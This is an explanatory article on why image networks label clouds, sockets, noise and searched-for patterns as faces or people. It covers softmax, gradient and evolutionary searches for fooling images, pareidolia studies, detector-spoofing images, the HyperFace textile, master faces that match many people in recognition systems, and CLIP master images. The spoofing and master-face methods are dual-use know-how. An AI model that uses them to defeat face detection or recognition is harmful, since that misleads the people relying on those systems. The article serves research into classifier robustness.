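# Why image networks label unnatural inputs as faces or people, and whether a learned classifier can serve as a specification

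## What does it mean for a network to see a person who is not there?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that scores a picture against every label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "chair" or "face". Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until the scores agree with the labels as often as possible, rather than writing its rules by hand. Related networks unlock phones, tag people in photo albums and detect pedestrians in front of cars.

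These networks may also label a cloud, a piece of machinery, random noise or a pattern made by another program as a face or a person, with near-certainty. This kind of error, called a false positive, matters to anyone who installs a camera, and it has also become a stock example in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people hope to use a trained network's output as the specification for an AI system, the statement of what the system is meant to achieve. If a search for images with a high face score ends in patterns that nobody would call a face, then a search for outcomes that a network scores as "good" might end just as badly. Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on how such scores arise.

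A network "sees" a person in a picture only in the sense that it computes a high score for the label "person" or "face".

### From pixels to a probability

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In an ordinary greyscale picture, each number runs from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A typical network, shown in *Lecture 11* of a Stanford course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2024), takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and produces 1,000 scores, one for each label.

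The simplest classifier turns pixel values into a label by multiplying and adding. In lecture slides, Batra works through an image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the results and a constant of 1.1, and gets a cat score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with a constant of 3.2, which give the same image a dog score of 437.9. The dog score is higher, so the classifier labels the image "dog".

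Modern networks stack many layers of this arithmetic. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the first layer weights and combines the pixels into somewhat smaller images that hold coarse patterns. A non-linear function transforms the result, and the next layer repeats the process with different weights. The outputs become more abstract with each layer.

The raw scores at the end are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total:

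p(label) = e^(logit of that label) / sum of e^(logit) over all the labels

Suppose a network has three labels and computes logits of 6 for face, 1 for cat and 0 for chair. Softmax raises e to each logit, which gives 403.4, 2.7 and 1, and then divides each result by their sum, 407.1. The resulting probabilities are 99.1% for face, 0.7% for cat and 0.2% for chair.

The probabilities must sum to one over the listed labels, and the list has no entry for "none of these", so the three labels share the full 100% whether the picture is a portrait or a photo of a gravel path. The calculation does not test whether any of the labels fits the picture. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019), which also gives the formula above, states that softmax rests on a "closed world assumption", under which every input belongs to one of the listed labels.

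Softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of −94, −99 and −100 produce the same 99.1%. Course notes from Calvin University compare softmax to a rule that turns players' skill scores into chances of winning. The comparison fits well because a beginner can be the favourite in a tournament if the other players are weaker.

The reported probability can also mislead in the other direction. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network with the labels "cat" and "dog" and a photograph that contains one of each. The output is 50% for each label, which looks like indecision, although the network may have detected strong signs of both animals. If the same network is given a photograph of a cactus, its probabilities for cat and dog must still add up to 100%.

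*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) calls the softmax probability a misleading measure of confidence on its own, but shows that the highest probability still separates correct answers from wrong ones, and familiar images from unfamiliar ones, clearly better than chance. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) notes that softmax has no built-in tendency to become less confident on images far from the training data. A network's "confidence" therefore means the probability it reports for its label, not how often that label is right.

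### Classifiers, detectors and recognition systems

A classifier labels a whole picture, whereas a detector marks where something is in it. Face detectors usually draw a box around each face. The textbook version in Birchfield uses a small classifier to score one window of the image at a time. The program slides the window across several scaled copies of the picture to find faces of different sizes, keeps the positions where the score passes a threshold, and merges duplicates. In many newer detectors, a network predicts the boxes directly.

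Unlike the three-label classifier above, a detector can return nothing. Most of a typical photograph is not a face, and training includes plenty of such background. When a detector draws a box around a cloud, the closed list of labels therefore cannot fully explain the error, because the detector could have reported no face, yet the face score passed the threshold. The number of windows a detector checks also contributes to such errors. If it judged 100,000 windows per photograph and wrongly found a face in one window in a million, about one photograph in ten would still have a false detection.

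A recognition system is also meant to identify whose face it is. The National Academies divide it into a detector, a feature extractor that turns the cropped face into a list of numbers called a template, and a comparator that reduces two templates to one similarity score. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes two uses of that score. In one-to-one matching, the system checks a face against a single known person, as when a phone unlocks. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for a match.

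In face detection, a false positive means that the system found a face where there is none. Face recognition uses the same term when the system matches images of two different people. That error attaches the wrong name to a real face and can have grave consequences.

### Climbing a score

Many of the strangest false positives come from a deliberate search that uses the gradient of a trained network's face score with respect to an image's pixels. For each pixel, the gradient gives how much the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter.

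For the four-pixel classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. Brightening the fourth pixel by one unit raises the cat score by 2.0, and brightening the second by one unit lowers it by 0.5. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, but close to any given image the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses this approximation to find the pixels that need the least change to affect a score the most. One backward pass through the network, called back-propagation, computes the whole gradient. Engineers also use back-propagation in training, but there they adjust the weights instead of the image.

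Activation maximisation repeats that move. Start with some image, compute the gradient of the chosen score, change every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the score, and compute the gradient again for the new image. In symbols, with *x* for the image, *S* for the score and η for a small step size:

new x = x + η · (gradient of S at x)

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, developed the method in order to find out what units inside a network respond to. Fleuret, in *Optimizing inputs*, gives a short program that begins with faint random noise and takes 250 steps towards the label "paper towel", with a penalty on edges in the picture. Simonyan and colleagues began with a blank image and sought a high value of

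S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where the second term is a penalty on large pixel values and λ sets its weight.

The researchers adjusted the image to increase the label's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other labels fall. They also tried increasing the probability, but the resulting pictures were less striking.

Maximizing a class's score and maximizing its probability can produce different images even with four pixels. With pixel values limited to the range from 0 to 255, Batra's cat score is highest, at 587.6, when the pixels are 255, 0, 255 and 255. But the dog score of that image is 921.2, so the classifier labels it a dog. The cat *probability* is highest when the pixels are 0, 0, 0 and 255, which gives a cat score of 511.1 and a dog score of 3.2. Even for this simple classifier, "the most cat-like image" has two different answers.

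### Three kinds of false positive

An image network can label an everyday object, such as a wall socket or the front of a car, as a face. People also see faces in such objects, which psychologists call pareidolia. This happens with ordinary pictures that nobody has altered or searched for. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) describes a milder, related error. Amazon's commercial face detector, Rekognition, was run over a large photo collection and marked many animal faces as human in the mammal categories. An animal's face is still a face, so how wrong the detector is depends on what the label means. Similarly, a portrait on a wall contains a face though no person is in the room, and whether a detector errs by marking it depends on what its owner wanted to find.

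An adversarial perturbation is different because someone has to compute it. In the simplest method, which Fleuret describes, one starts with an ordinary photograph and alters it with a few gradient steps that increase the network's error on the correct label. The network soon assigns a different label, although the human eye can't distinguish the new picture from the original. To obtain a particular wrong label, one increases that label's score. A photograph of an empty room could therefore get a high score for "person" while still looking like an empty room to anyone who saw it.

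The search for a fooling image starts from noise, a blank canvas or a random pattern instead of a photograph, so the result is not based on any real scene. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) named these images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, where they produced pictures that people could not recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

These cases support different conclusions. A face-like socket is evidence about the mistakes a network makes on ordinary pictures. Adversarial perturbations and fooling images are evidence about what a search can find when it is guided by the network's score. An image that took thousands of steps to construct may be so rare that no camera would capture it in a century. That would reassure someone who used the network on photographs, but not someone who planned to have a powerful program raise the score.

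The two kinds of input found by search differ in degree. A perturbed photograph must stay close to the original, but if the search removes that limit and keeps raising the network's score for the class, the pattern can gradually hide the photograph.

Missing a person who is there is the opposite error and a separate subject, which also includes disguises and patterns meant to hide someone from a detector. The error can be severe. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 test, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which some systems built on older methods detected 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects but about 76% of darker-skinned ones in certain scenarios.

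### Most of the evidence is not about faces

Much of the best-known research on these errors used networks trained on the 1,000-label subset of ImageNet, a large repository of labelled photographs, that served for an annual competition. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), only three of those labels fall under "person" (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), while 118 are breeds of dog.

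*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers allowed no label that was a broader category of another label on the list. Because the list included "scuba diver", it could not also include "person".

Faces nonetheless appear in about 243,000 of 1,431,093 ImageNet images, roughly 17%, according to *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*. The share ranged from 97.5% for the bridegroom category to 0.1% for a species of saltwater fish. A network trained on these images has had many chances to develop internal detectors for eyes and mouths, but it doesn't output a score for faces. The closest score is the one for "groom", which may depend as much on a suit and a bouquet as on the man's face.

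Nguyen and colleagues tested networks that sorted ImageNet objects and handwritten digits. Their paper mentions face recognition only in a security camera that an attacker might one day fool. Face networks learn by similar methods from similar data, so it is reasonable to expect similar failures from them, but this remains an extrapolation until someone tests a network that has a face or a person among its labels. A network's label list is worth checking before applying any result about what it "sees" to people.

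## Which everyday objects do networks mistake for faces or people?

Programs that do have "face" or "person" on their list of labels provide evidence about everyday objects. The oldest one still worth studying is also the easiest to understand, because a reader can work through its tests by hand.

### Light and dark rectangles

Paul Viola and Michael Jones published their face detector in 2001, and McCoyd and Wagner still called it the industry standard in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016). It checks whether a greyscale image window contains a face. Each basic test compares the difference in average brightness between two rectangles with a threshold. The strip across the eyes is usually darker than the strip across the cheeks, and the bridge of the nose is lighter than the eyes, so tests for these two differences are useful early on.

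Suppose a wall socket has a plate of brightness 200, with two round holes of brightness 40 and a dark slot below them. If the holes fill a quarter of the "eye" strip, the strip's average brightness is 160. The bare plastic just beneath it averages 200, so the difference is 40, and the socket passes if the threshold is, say, 20. It also passes the nose test, since the plastic between the holes is lighter than the holes. The slot darkens the lower part of the plate much as a mouth would. Because the eye test compares only average brightness, holes can pass it just as eyes do.

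The detector arranges its tests in a cascade. Early stages use a few tests with large rectangles, and later stages use more tests with smaller ones. The program drops a window as soon as it fails a stage. If each of ten stages lets through 99% of windows with faces and 30% of windows without them, about 90% of windows with faces and about six in a million windows without faces pass all ten.

That multiplication treats the stages as independent, which is wrong for a socket. A window with two dark spots above a bar already has the layout that the later stages check in finer detail, so it should survive much more often than a patch of gravel. Whether a particular socket passes every stage depends on those finer tests. McCoyd and Wagner deliberately built images that the detector accepts but people don't recognise as faces.

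### A modern detector and five thousand illusory faces

Neural detectors learn their own features, and ordinary objects fool them much less easily. For *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues collected five thousand web images in which people see a face where there is none. They searched a huge set of captioned pictures for phrases such as "accidental faces" and removed pictures of real people and animals. One annotator drew a box around each illusory face and described it. She judged only 47% of the faces to be accidental rather than designed.

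The researchers then ran two versions of RetinaFace, a leading detector of human faces, one built on a small network (MobileNet) and the other on a larger network (ResNet50). They scored each version by average precision, which combines the share of the detector's boxes that match the annotator's with the share of the annotator's boxes that the detector finds, across all thresholds. Complete agreement would score 100%, but a score of 7.9% doesn't mean that the detector found 7.9% of the faces.

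| Extra training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Training on animal faces made the detector much better at finding illusory faces, although it saw none during that training. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that this closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. Measured from the control row, their estimate is right for the ResNet50 version (50%) but too high for the MobileNet version (29%). Most of the other changes they tried, such as corrupting the training photographs, had little or no effect.

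The researchers suggest that animals see illusory faces because they evolved a broad notion of a face, which they need to notice predators and prey of many shapes. The experiment does show that training a detector on a broader set of faces makes it accept more objects as faces, but it can't show that human vision developed this tendency in the same way.

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) cropped 4,522 of the illusory faces and ran another version of RetinaFace on the crops. It detected a face in 51 of them, or 1.1%. The rate was 2.5% for faces that the annotator had described as human-like and 0.7% for the rest.

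The same researchers tried YOLOv8, a general object detector with a "person" label, which reported a person in 8.6% of the face-like crops. Pareidolia can't explain these detections, because on a subset of 400 images, YOLOv8 reported a person about as often in crops taken from the background (6.5%) as in the face-like crops (6.25%).

### How busy does a picture have to be?

Hamilton and colleagues also asked why people don't see faces in every textured surface. The simpler of their models has four regions, one for each eye, one for the nose and one for the mouth. Features of each kind fall at random over the picture, at an average rate of λ per region. A false face appears when every region contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds.

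The chance of exactly one right feature in a region is λe^(−λ). The chance that all three wrong kinds are absent is e^(−3λ). Multiplying the two gives λe^(−4λ) for one region, and for all four:

P(false face) = λ⁴ · e^(−16λ)

The first factor grows as the picture gets busier, and the second shrinks. Their product is highest at λ = 1/4, where each region holds an average of one feature of any kind, and the chance of a false face is about 1 in 14,000. At λ = 1 the chance drops to about 1 in 9 million because stray features rule out nearly every candidate. At λ = 0.01 it is lower still because there are almost always too few features to form a face. On this account, a plate with three marks on it is more likely to be mistaken for a face than a blank wall, which has too few features, or gravel, which has too many.

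To test for such a peak, the researchers showed 14 people random noise images at nine levels of fineness and asked them to count the faces. The counts peaked at a middle level. The Viola-Jones detector and the retrained versions of RetinaFace also found the most faces at medium complexity. This agreement is encouraging for the model, but the neural detectors had extra training, and the researchers counted every detection above 10% confidence. A detector in a camera would normally use a stricter threshold.

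Detectors trained to find illusory faces also have trouble with broadly the same faces in real objects as people do. In *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, Villani and Maiello (2026) took 75 images from the same collection, sorted by how hard the annotator had found the face to spot, and added 25 control images. Seven people detected fewer of the harder faces, and two detectors trained on illusory faces were less confident on them.

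### Which training makes a network see faces in objects?

The animal-face result came from adding pictures to an existing detector. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) instead trained five networks of the same design on different combinations of three tasks: sorting objects into categories, telling individual people apart, and separating faces from objects. None was trained on illusory faces. They then showed each network 32 real faces, 32 illusory faces and 32 matching objects, and compared the activity inside it.

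In the three networks trained to sort objects, the illusory faces resembled real faces more strongly in the deeper layers. In the two networks trained only to identify people, the resemblance was weak and faded. Training a network only to tell people apart apparently makes it very good at distinguishing real faces from everything else, including objects that look like faces.

In a second test, Gupta and Dobs examined which parts of an illusory face pushed a network towards the answer "face". They hid parts of the pictures and marked the pixels that affected the output. In the network trained both to identify people and to sort objects, 72% of the pixels in the "eye" regions counted towards "face". In the other four networks the figure was between 42% and 52%, which showed no clear preference for the eyes, though three of them relied on the mouth.

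Gupta and Dobs conclude that a network needs both kinds of training to use the eyes of an illusory face as people do, but they tested only one network design on 32 illusory faces, which is limited evidence that both are necessary. The network trained on both tasks also matched recordings of human brain activity no better than the one trained only to sort objects. The results better support the weaker claim that object training matters, which fits the effect of animal faces on RetinaFace. A network trained only on human faces is fairly unlikely to mistake household objects for faces.

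### Asking a model in words

Vision-language models take an image and text as input, and many reply in text. They have been trained on a very broad range of web images, and they make a different pattern of errors.

Chen and colleagues gave several such models the cropped illusory faces and five possible labels: human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. The instructions defined "human" as "a human face". LLaVA-1.5 chose "human" for 56% of the 3,408 crops that the annotator had read as something other than human, Qwen2-VL for 51% and SmolVLM for 5%. The researchers also tested two sizes of CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The larger (L/14) gave "human" the best score for 45% of these crops and the smaller (B/32) for 15%.

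Those rates alone can't show that the face-like pattern caused the answer, so Chen and colleagues added three controls for 400 of the images: a piece of the background, the same crop cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a flat patch of the crop's average colour. The table gives the share of each that the models labelled "human".

| Model | Face-like crop | Background | Shuffled crop | Flat colour |
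|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 behaves roughly as one would expect of a model with pareidolia, answering "human" less often when the face-like arrangement is removed. Qwen2-VL labelled half of the illusory faces "human", nearly the same rate as LLaVA-1.5, but calling this pareidolia would be a mistake. It also labelled every flat patch "human", and gave the same answer when the researchers sent the question with no picture. When they asked it to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person in all of them.

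CLIP behaves oddly because, as in the earlier softmax example, it must choose one of the labels it is given. It picks the label whose text best matches the picture, and "none of the above" describes nothing that a picture could match. When Chen and colleagues used four descriptions per label, with concrete ones such as "household objects without a face" for the last label, the smaller version's rate fell from 86% to 22% on shuffled crops and to zero on flat patches.

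Wording mattered just as much for the models that reply in text. Given only the names of the five labels, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11% of the face-like crops. Widening the definition of "human" and hinting that the crop might contain a face-like pattern raised this to 96%, but the model then also answered "human" for every flat patch. An error rate of 56% or 5% therefore depends on both the model and the question. SmolVLM's rate stayed between 4% and 6% under every wording. It also called 93% of real faces human under the standard wording, so it wasn't simply avoiding the label.

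Among the illusory faces that the annotator saw as non-human, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and the larger CLIP gave the label "human" most often to those she saw as aliens or monsters, and least often to those she saw as animals. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned the word "face" from captions in which the face nearly always belongs to a person. This is plausible, and CLIP does place the phrase "a face" closer to "a human face" than to the other labels, but nobody has retrained a model to check. All of these models were small, freely available and well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those systems.

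A related test suggests that some of the errors depend on how the model is queried. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) assembled about 1,200 pictures of 16 kinds of animal and object, some real and some look-alikes such as toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. With the best pair of text descriptions, CLIP told real from look-alike 81% of the time. Some reasonable wordings scored barely above the roughly 58% that always guessing "look-alike" would have achieved.

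The researchers then computed the average difference between look-alikes and real things in CLIP's internal representations, leaving out the category under test. Sorting the pictures by that difference alone was 88% accurate, and combining it with a text description raised accuracy to about 95%. So CLIP contains information about the distinction that ordinary wording doesn't extract. The 16 categories don't include human faces, so the result applies to faces only by analogy.

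### Sockets, statues and blank patches

The blog post *large language models and pareidolia* (2025) describes photo software that was supposed to collect friends' faces for tagging, but offered the writer a painting of Ada Lovelace and a bust of Charles Babbage. He grants that both are faces, but says no human would have made the mistake.

A modern detector trained on human faces mistakes sockets, car fronts and stained wood for faces much less often than people do, but it is hard to say how much less. Hamilton and colleagues chose their images because someone had seen a face in them, so the human rate is close to 100% by construction. The detector's 1.1% rate comes from pictures that nobody chose for their effect on detectors. A fair comparison would also collect ordinary photographs in which a detector found a face and ask people what they saw. The closest data here are 400 background crops,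 in which RetinaFace found a face once. It also found a face in only one of the 400 face-like crops from the same photographs.

The older detector, Viola-Jones, may have been less likely than people to detect a face even when one was there. McCoyd and Wagner blended a photograph of a face with a picture of granite. Viola-Jones lost the face once granite made up more than 16% of the mixture, whereas the two researchers could still make it out until 58%. Viola-Jones also lost the face before they did when it was blended with sand or plain grey, though the researchers were the only human judges.

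Vision-language models are hard to rank. When asked to choose among kinds of face, some call an object human in about half the cases where the annotator saw an animal, a cartoon or a monster, but SmolVLM rarely does. Their least human-like error was Qwen2-VL's report of a person in a patch of flat colour.

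## How are images made that a network is sure are a face?

Images that people can't make sense of but a network labels with near-certainty usually come from a search, in which a program repeatedly changes an image and keeps the changes that raise the network's score. Ordinary objects, by contrast, get a high face score by accident. Nguyen and colleagues introduced these fooling images in an experiment, and they say they had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures of the things the network could label.

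### A champion for every label

The researchers used two already-trained networks. AlexNet learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and assigns each image one of 1,000 labels. LeNet learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits, assigns each image one of ten labels, and mislabels fewer than one test digit in a hundred.

The search works like animal breeding. For each label, the program keeps the image that has so far received the highest confidence. In each round, it copies a random image from this archive, alters the copy at random and runs it through the network. The copy replaces the stored image for every label on which it receives higher confidence. It can replace several images at once, so a descendant of the best "starfish" may become the best "baseball". The program doesn't need access to the network's weights, because it makes alterations at random and uses only the network's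 output to choose which images to keep.

The images such a search can find depend on how it stores them, and Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways. One, the pixel encoding, stores every pixel's values separately. It starts from random noise, and at first each value has a one-in-ten chance of changing when the program alters an image. The resulting images look like static on an untuned television.

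The pattern encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and returns a colour. Because the same network colours the whole picture, a single change to it alters many pixels together. If the network passes *x* through a bell curve centred on the middle of the picture, the left half mirrors the right. A sine wave applied to *y* makes the picture repeat from top to bottom.

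This encoding can produce pictures of recognisable things. People had used it on the website PicBreeder to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's label for an image was often related to the name its breeder had chosen.

The table gives the median confidence that the search reached.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
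| LeNet (digits) | Pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Within 50 generations, every run of the pixel search had found, for each digit, an unrecognisable image that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet seemed much harder to fool with the pixel encoding, but for 45 labels the search still found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

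The low median for AlexNet reflected the weakness of the pixel search more than the strength of the network, since the pattern encoding reached 88.11% on AlexNet in a quarter of the generations. The low median was therefore weaker support than it first seemed for Nguyen and colleagues' suspicion that LeNet was easy to fool because it had learned from so few images. More generally, the failure of one kind of search doesn't show that a network is hard to fool.

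For comparison, the researchers ran AlexNet on 50,000 real photographs. Its median confidence was 60.3% overall and 86.7% on the photographs it labelled correctly. A confidence cutoff high enough to reject the typical fooling image would also reject the typical photograph.

AlexNet was hardest to fool on breeds of dog and cat. The researchers offer two explanations, which the experiment can't separate. AlexNet was trained on far more pictures of dogs and cats than of most things, so it may have learned them better. Or softmax may be responsible, because an image that resembles one spaniel also raises the logits of the other spaniels, which then share the probability.

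A third method, activation maximisation, changes an image to raise the probability that the network gives a chosen label. Nguyen and colleagues started with the average of all ImageNet images plus a little noise and stopped at 99.99%, when the images were still mostly unrecognisable. Simonyan and colleagues had used the same method to make pictures that people could partly recognise. The results differed mainly because of the penalties on the image. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on large pixel values, the pictures became clearer and the average confidence fell to 98.6%.

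### What the fooling images contain

A person who knows the label can recognize some of the object's features in many of the pattern images. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Among the digits, images labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search only has to find features that separate one label from the others on the list, and assembling them into a whole object does not help.

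Many of the images also repeat one motif. The pattern encoding produces repetition easily, so the researchers tested whether the extra copies raised the score or were only a side effect. They erased some of the copies by hand and ran the images through AlexNet again. In many cases the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it.

Nguyen and colleagues infer that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. If AlexNet had learned how foxes are put together, many pairs of fox ears in a picture should make it less confident that the picture shows a fox. The removal test is consistent with this inference, but the drops in confidence were small. If a face network worked the same way, a sheet of repeated eyes might get a higher face score than a portrait.

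Separate runs produced different patterns for the same label, which suggests that a network can be fooled in many ways. Within one run, the highest-scoring images for related labels, such as three kinds of lizard, were similar. The researchers entered some of the images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted them and gave them an award.

### Do the images fool other networks?

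Many images made to fool one network also fool another, so they do not exploit only the first network's quirks. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, bred pattern images on each and showed them to the other. In the ImageNet pair, the other network gave 64.4% of the images the same label, and both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for 6.1% of the images. For the digit networks, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

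Fewer images, about one in five, carried over between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images bred on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those bred on AlexNet. Guessing among 1,000 labels would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the images clearly depend on something the networks have in common.

Combining several networks doesn't solve the problem if the search can use their combined output. The researchers averaged the confidence of three networks of different designs and evolved images to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels. Since no network's confidence can exceed 100%, each of the three must have been at least 70% confident in those images. The researchers also retrained networks on fooling images, which helped on ImageNet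 but not on digits.

### Searches guided by a face detector

ImageNet has no "face" label, so these results apply to faces only by analogy. Two years earlier, however, the programmer Phil McCarthy had run a similar search on a face detector. His program, Pareidoloop, was circulating by late July 2012, when Norwood posted results from running it for a few hours (*Pareidoloop*, 2012). The program draws random polygons until the detector reports a face, then makes random changes and keeps those that raise the detector's confidence (PetaPixel, *Using a Face Detector to Generate Creepy Mugs from Random Polygons*, 2012).

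Pareidoloop's pictures look like faces to people as well. Discover's *Look at This Computer Program Sees Faces in Random Shapes* describes lips, a beard and a sea captain's hat emerging from grey fragments. The evidence is informal, because bloggers chose which pictures to post and nobody counted how many looked like nothing. Still, the pictures differ strikingly from the ImageNet images. One plausible reason is that overlapping polygons make broad patches of light and shade like those on a real face, whereas a search that sets each pixel separately has no bias towards such patches.

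The detector alone doesn't guarantee a recognisable result. McCoyd and Wagner used the Viola-Jones detector to search in the opposite direction, starting with a photograph of a face and removing whatever made it look like one to people. Simple blending had failed because the detector stopped finding the face before people stopped seeing it. When they replaced random sets of pixels instead, the detector kept finding the face much longer with some sets than with others, so they used the detector to choose which pixels to replace.

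McCoyd and Wagner's program picks a random pixel and moves its brightness halfway towards that of a cover picture, such as granite or plain white. It keeps the change if the detector still reports a face and undoes it otherwise. This worked even though the detector, Viola-Jones, returns only a yes or no, without a score or gradient to guide the search. With granite, sand and white as covers, the program reached images that Viola-Jones accepted as faces but that didn't stand out as faces to McCoyd and Wagner, who were again the only human judges. With plain grey, a visible grid remained.

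When the researchers displayed these images on a tablet and filmed them with a webcam, the detector no longer found a face. They then included the camera's blur and noise in the search, and the detector found a face in one of the new images 97% of the time after it was displayed and filmed.

The artist Adam Harvey designed a textile pattern called HyperFace from simplified faces that strongly activate the Viola-Jones face detector. It was first shown as a scarf design at the Sundance Film Festival in 2017. Harvey explains in *HyperFace* that the pattern surrounds the wearer's face with decoys instead of hiding it. A program that keeps only the face with the highest confidence may then pick one on the scarf.

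Press accounts use the number 1,200 for two different things. KUNC's *Covert Fashion Provides Camouflage Against Surveillance Software* (2017) reports 1,200 pixelated faces in the fabric, while Vice's *Countersurveillance Textiles Trick Computer Vision Software* reports that an early prototype produced more than 1,200 possible detections. The number of detections depends heavily on the detector's settings. For one test image on his page, Harvey lowered the minimum face size and displayed candidates that a typical setup would discard.

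Harvey designed the displayed patterns only for Viola-Jones and tested them on no other detector. He writes that they worked widely because so many systems relied on the same detector file, which is no longer true now that neural detectors have spread. He never sold the pattern, and he thinks it is no longer useful as camouflage.

### Master faces

A search can also target the step after detection, in which a recognition system decides whose face it has found. Each face's template is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and two faces match if their templates are closer together than a set threshold. A master face has a template within that threshold of many different people's templates. It can look like an ordinary face, so it isn't a fooling image in the sense used above. The system correctly detects a face but misidentifies whose it is.

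In *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security*, Nazari measured how many people nine such templates can cover. He tested six recognition networks on a public collection of 5,749 people, with different ways of cropping the faces and setting the threshold. Coverage ranged from 0.23% (about 13 people) to 58.1% (about 3,340). The low end is close to harmless, since nine templates that each matched a single person would cover 0.16%.

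The usual test of face recognition barely detects this difference. It measures how often a system correctly decides whether two photographs show the same person. One network scored 99.65% in a setup where nine templates covered 47.2% of the people, and 99.58% in another where coverage was 0.23%. Random pairs measure average performance and may miss the most crowded spot on the map, which is what a search looks for.

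Even in the safest setup, Nazari could nearly always find a single template in each of the six networks that matched everyone in a random group of two, three or four people. This is consistent with the low coverage figure, because four people are only a small fraction of 5,749.

The headline percentages overstate how many people a face image would match, because they describe templates. Turning a template into an image loses 3% to 12% of the coverage in the most vulnerable setup and more in others. Nazari also searched for templates using the same people he then counted, so the figures don't measure how many strangers a master face would match. The report has a single author and uses one collection of photographs, but it agrees with a 2021 study Nazari cites, in which nine face images generated by Shmelkin, Wolf and Friedlander matched 43.82% of the people in the same collection.

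### One image for many captions

A caption can take the place of a person in this kind of attack. CLIP, the network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, turns the picture and the text into two lists of numbers and compares their directions:

s(image, text) = (g · f) / (‖g‖ ‖f‖)

Here *g* is the list for the image and *f* is the list for the text. The score is 1 when the two point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. A genuine picture with a fitting caption scores only about 0.3, so other images could score much higher.

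In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for a single image that would score higher than the genuine picture for many captions at once. They scored each candidate image against every caption and tried to raise the lowest score. If they had raised the average instead, an image could have succeeded by scoring very high on a few captions and poorly on the rest.

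The researchers first targeted the titles of ten famous artworks. CLIP gives the *Mona Lisa* a score of 0.32 for its own title and *Girl with a Pearl Earring* 0.29. The researchers then followed the gradient from random noise to make an unrecognisable image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles. This image had the highest known score for "Mona Lisa" in the test, above the painting itself.

The researchers also tried an evolutionary search that needs only CLIP's scores. It varied the compressed code that an image generator's decoder turns into a picture, rather than individual pixels. The resulting image scored lower, at 0.32 to 0.38, but roughly equalled or beat every artwork. For a third image, the researchers started with a natural picture and let each pixel value change by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. This image scored 0.45 to 0.49 and still resembled a natural picture, with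 some odd patterns on top.

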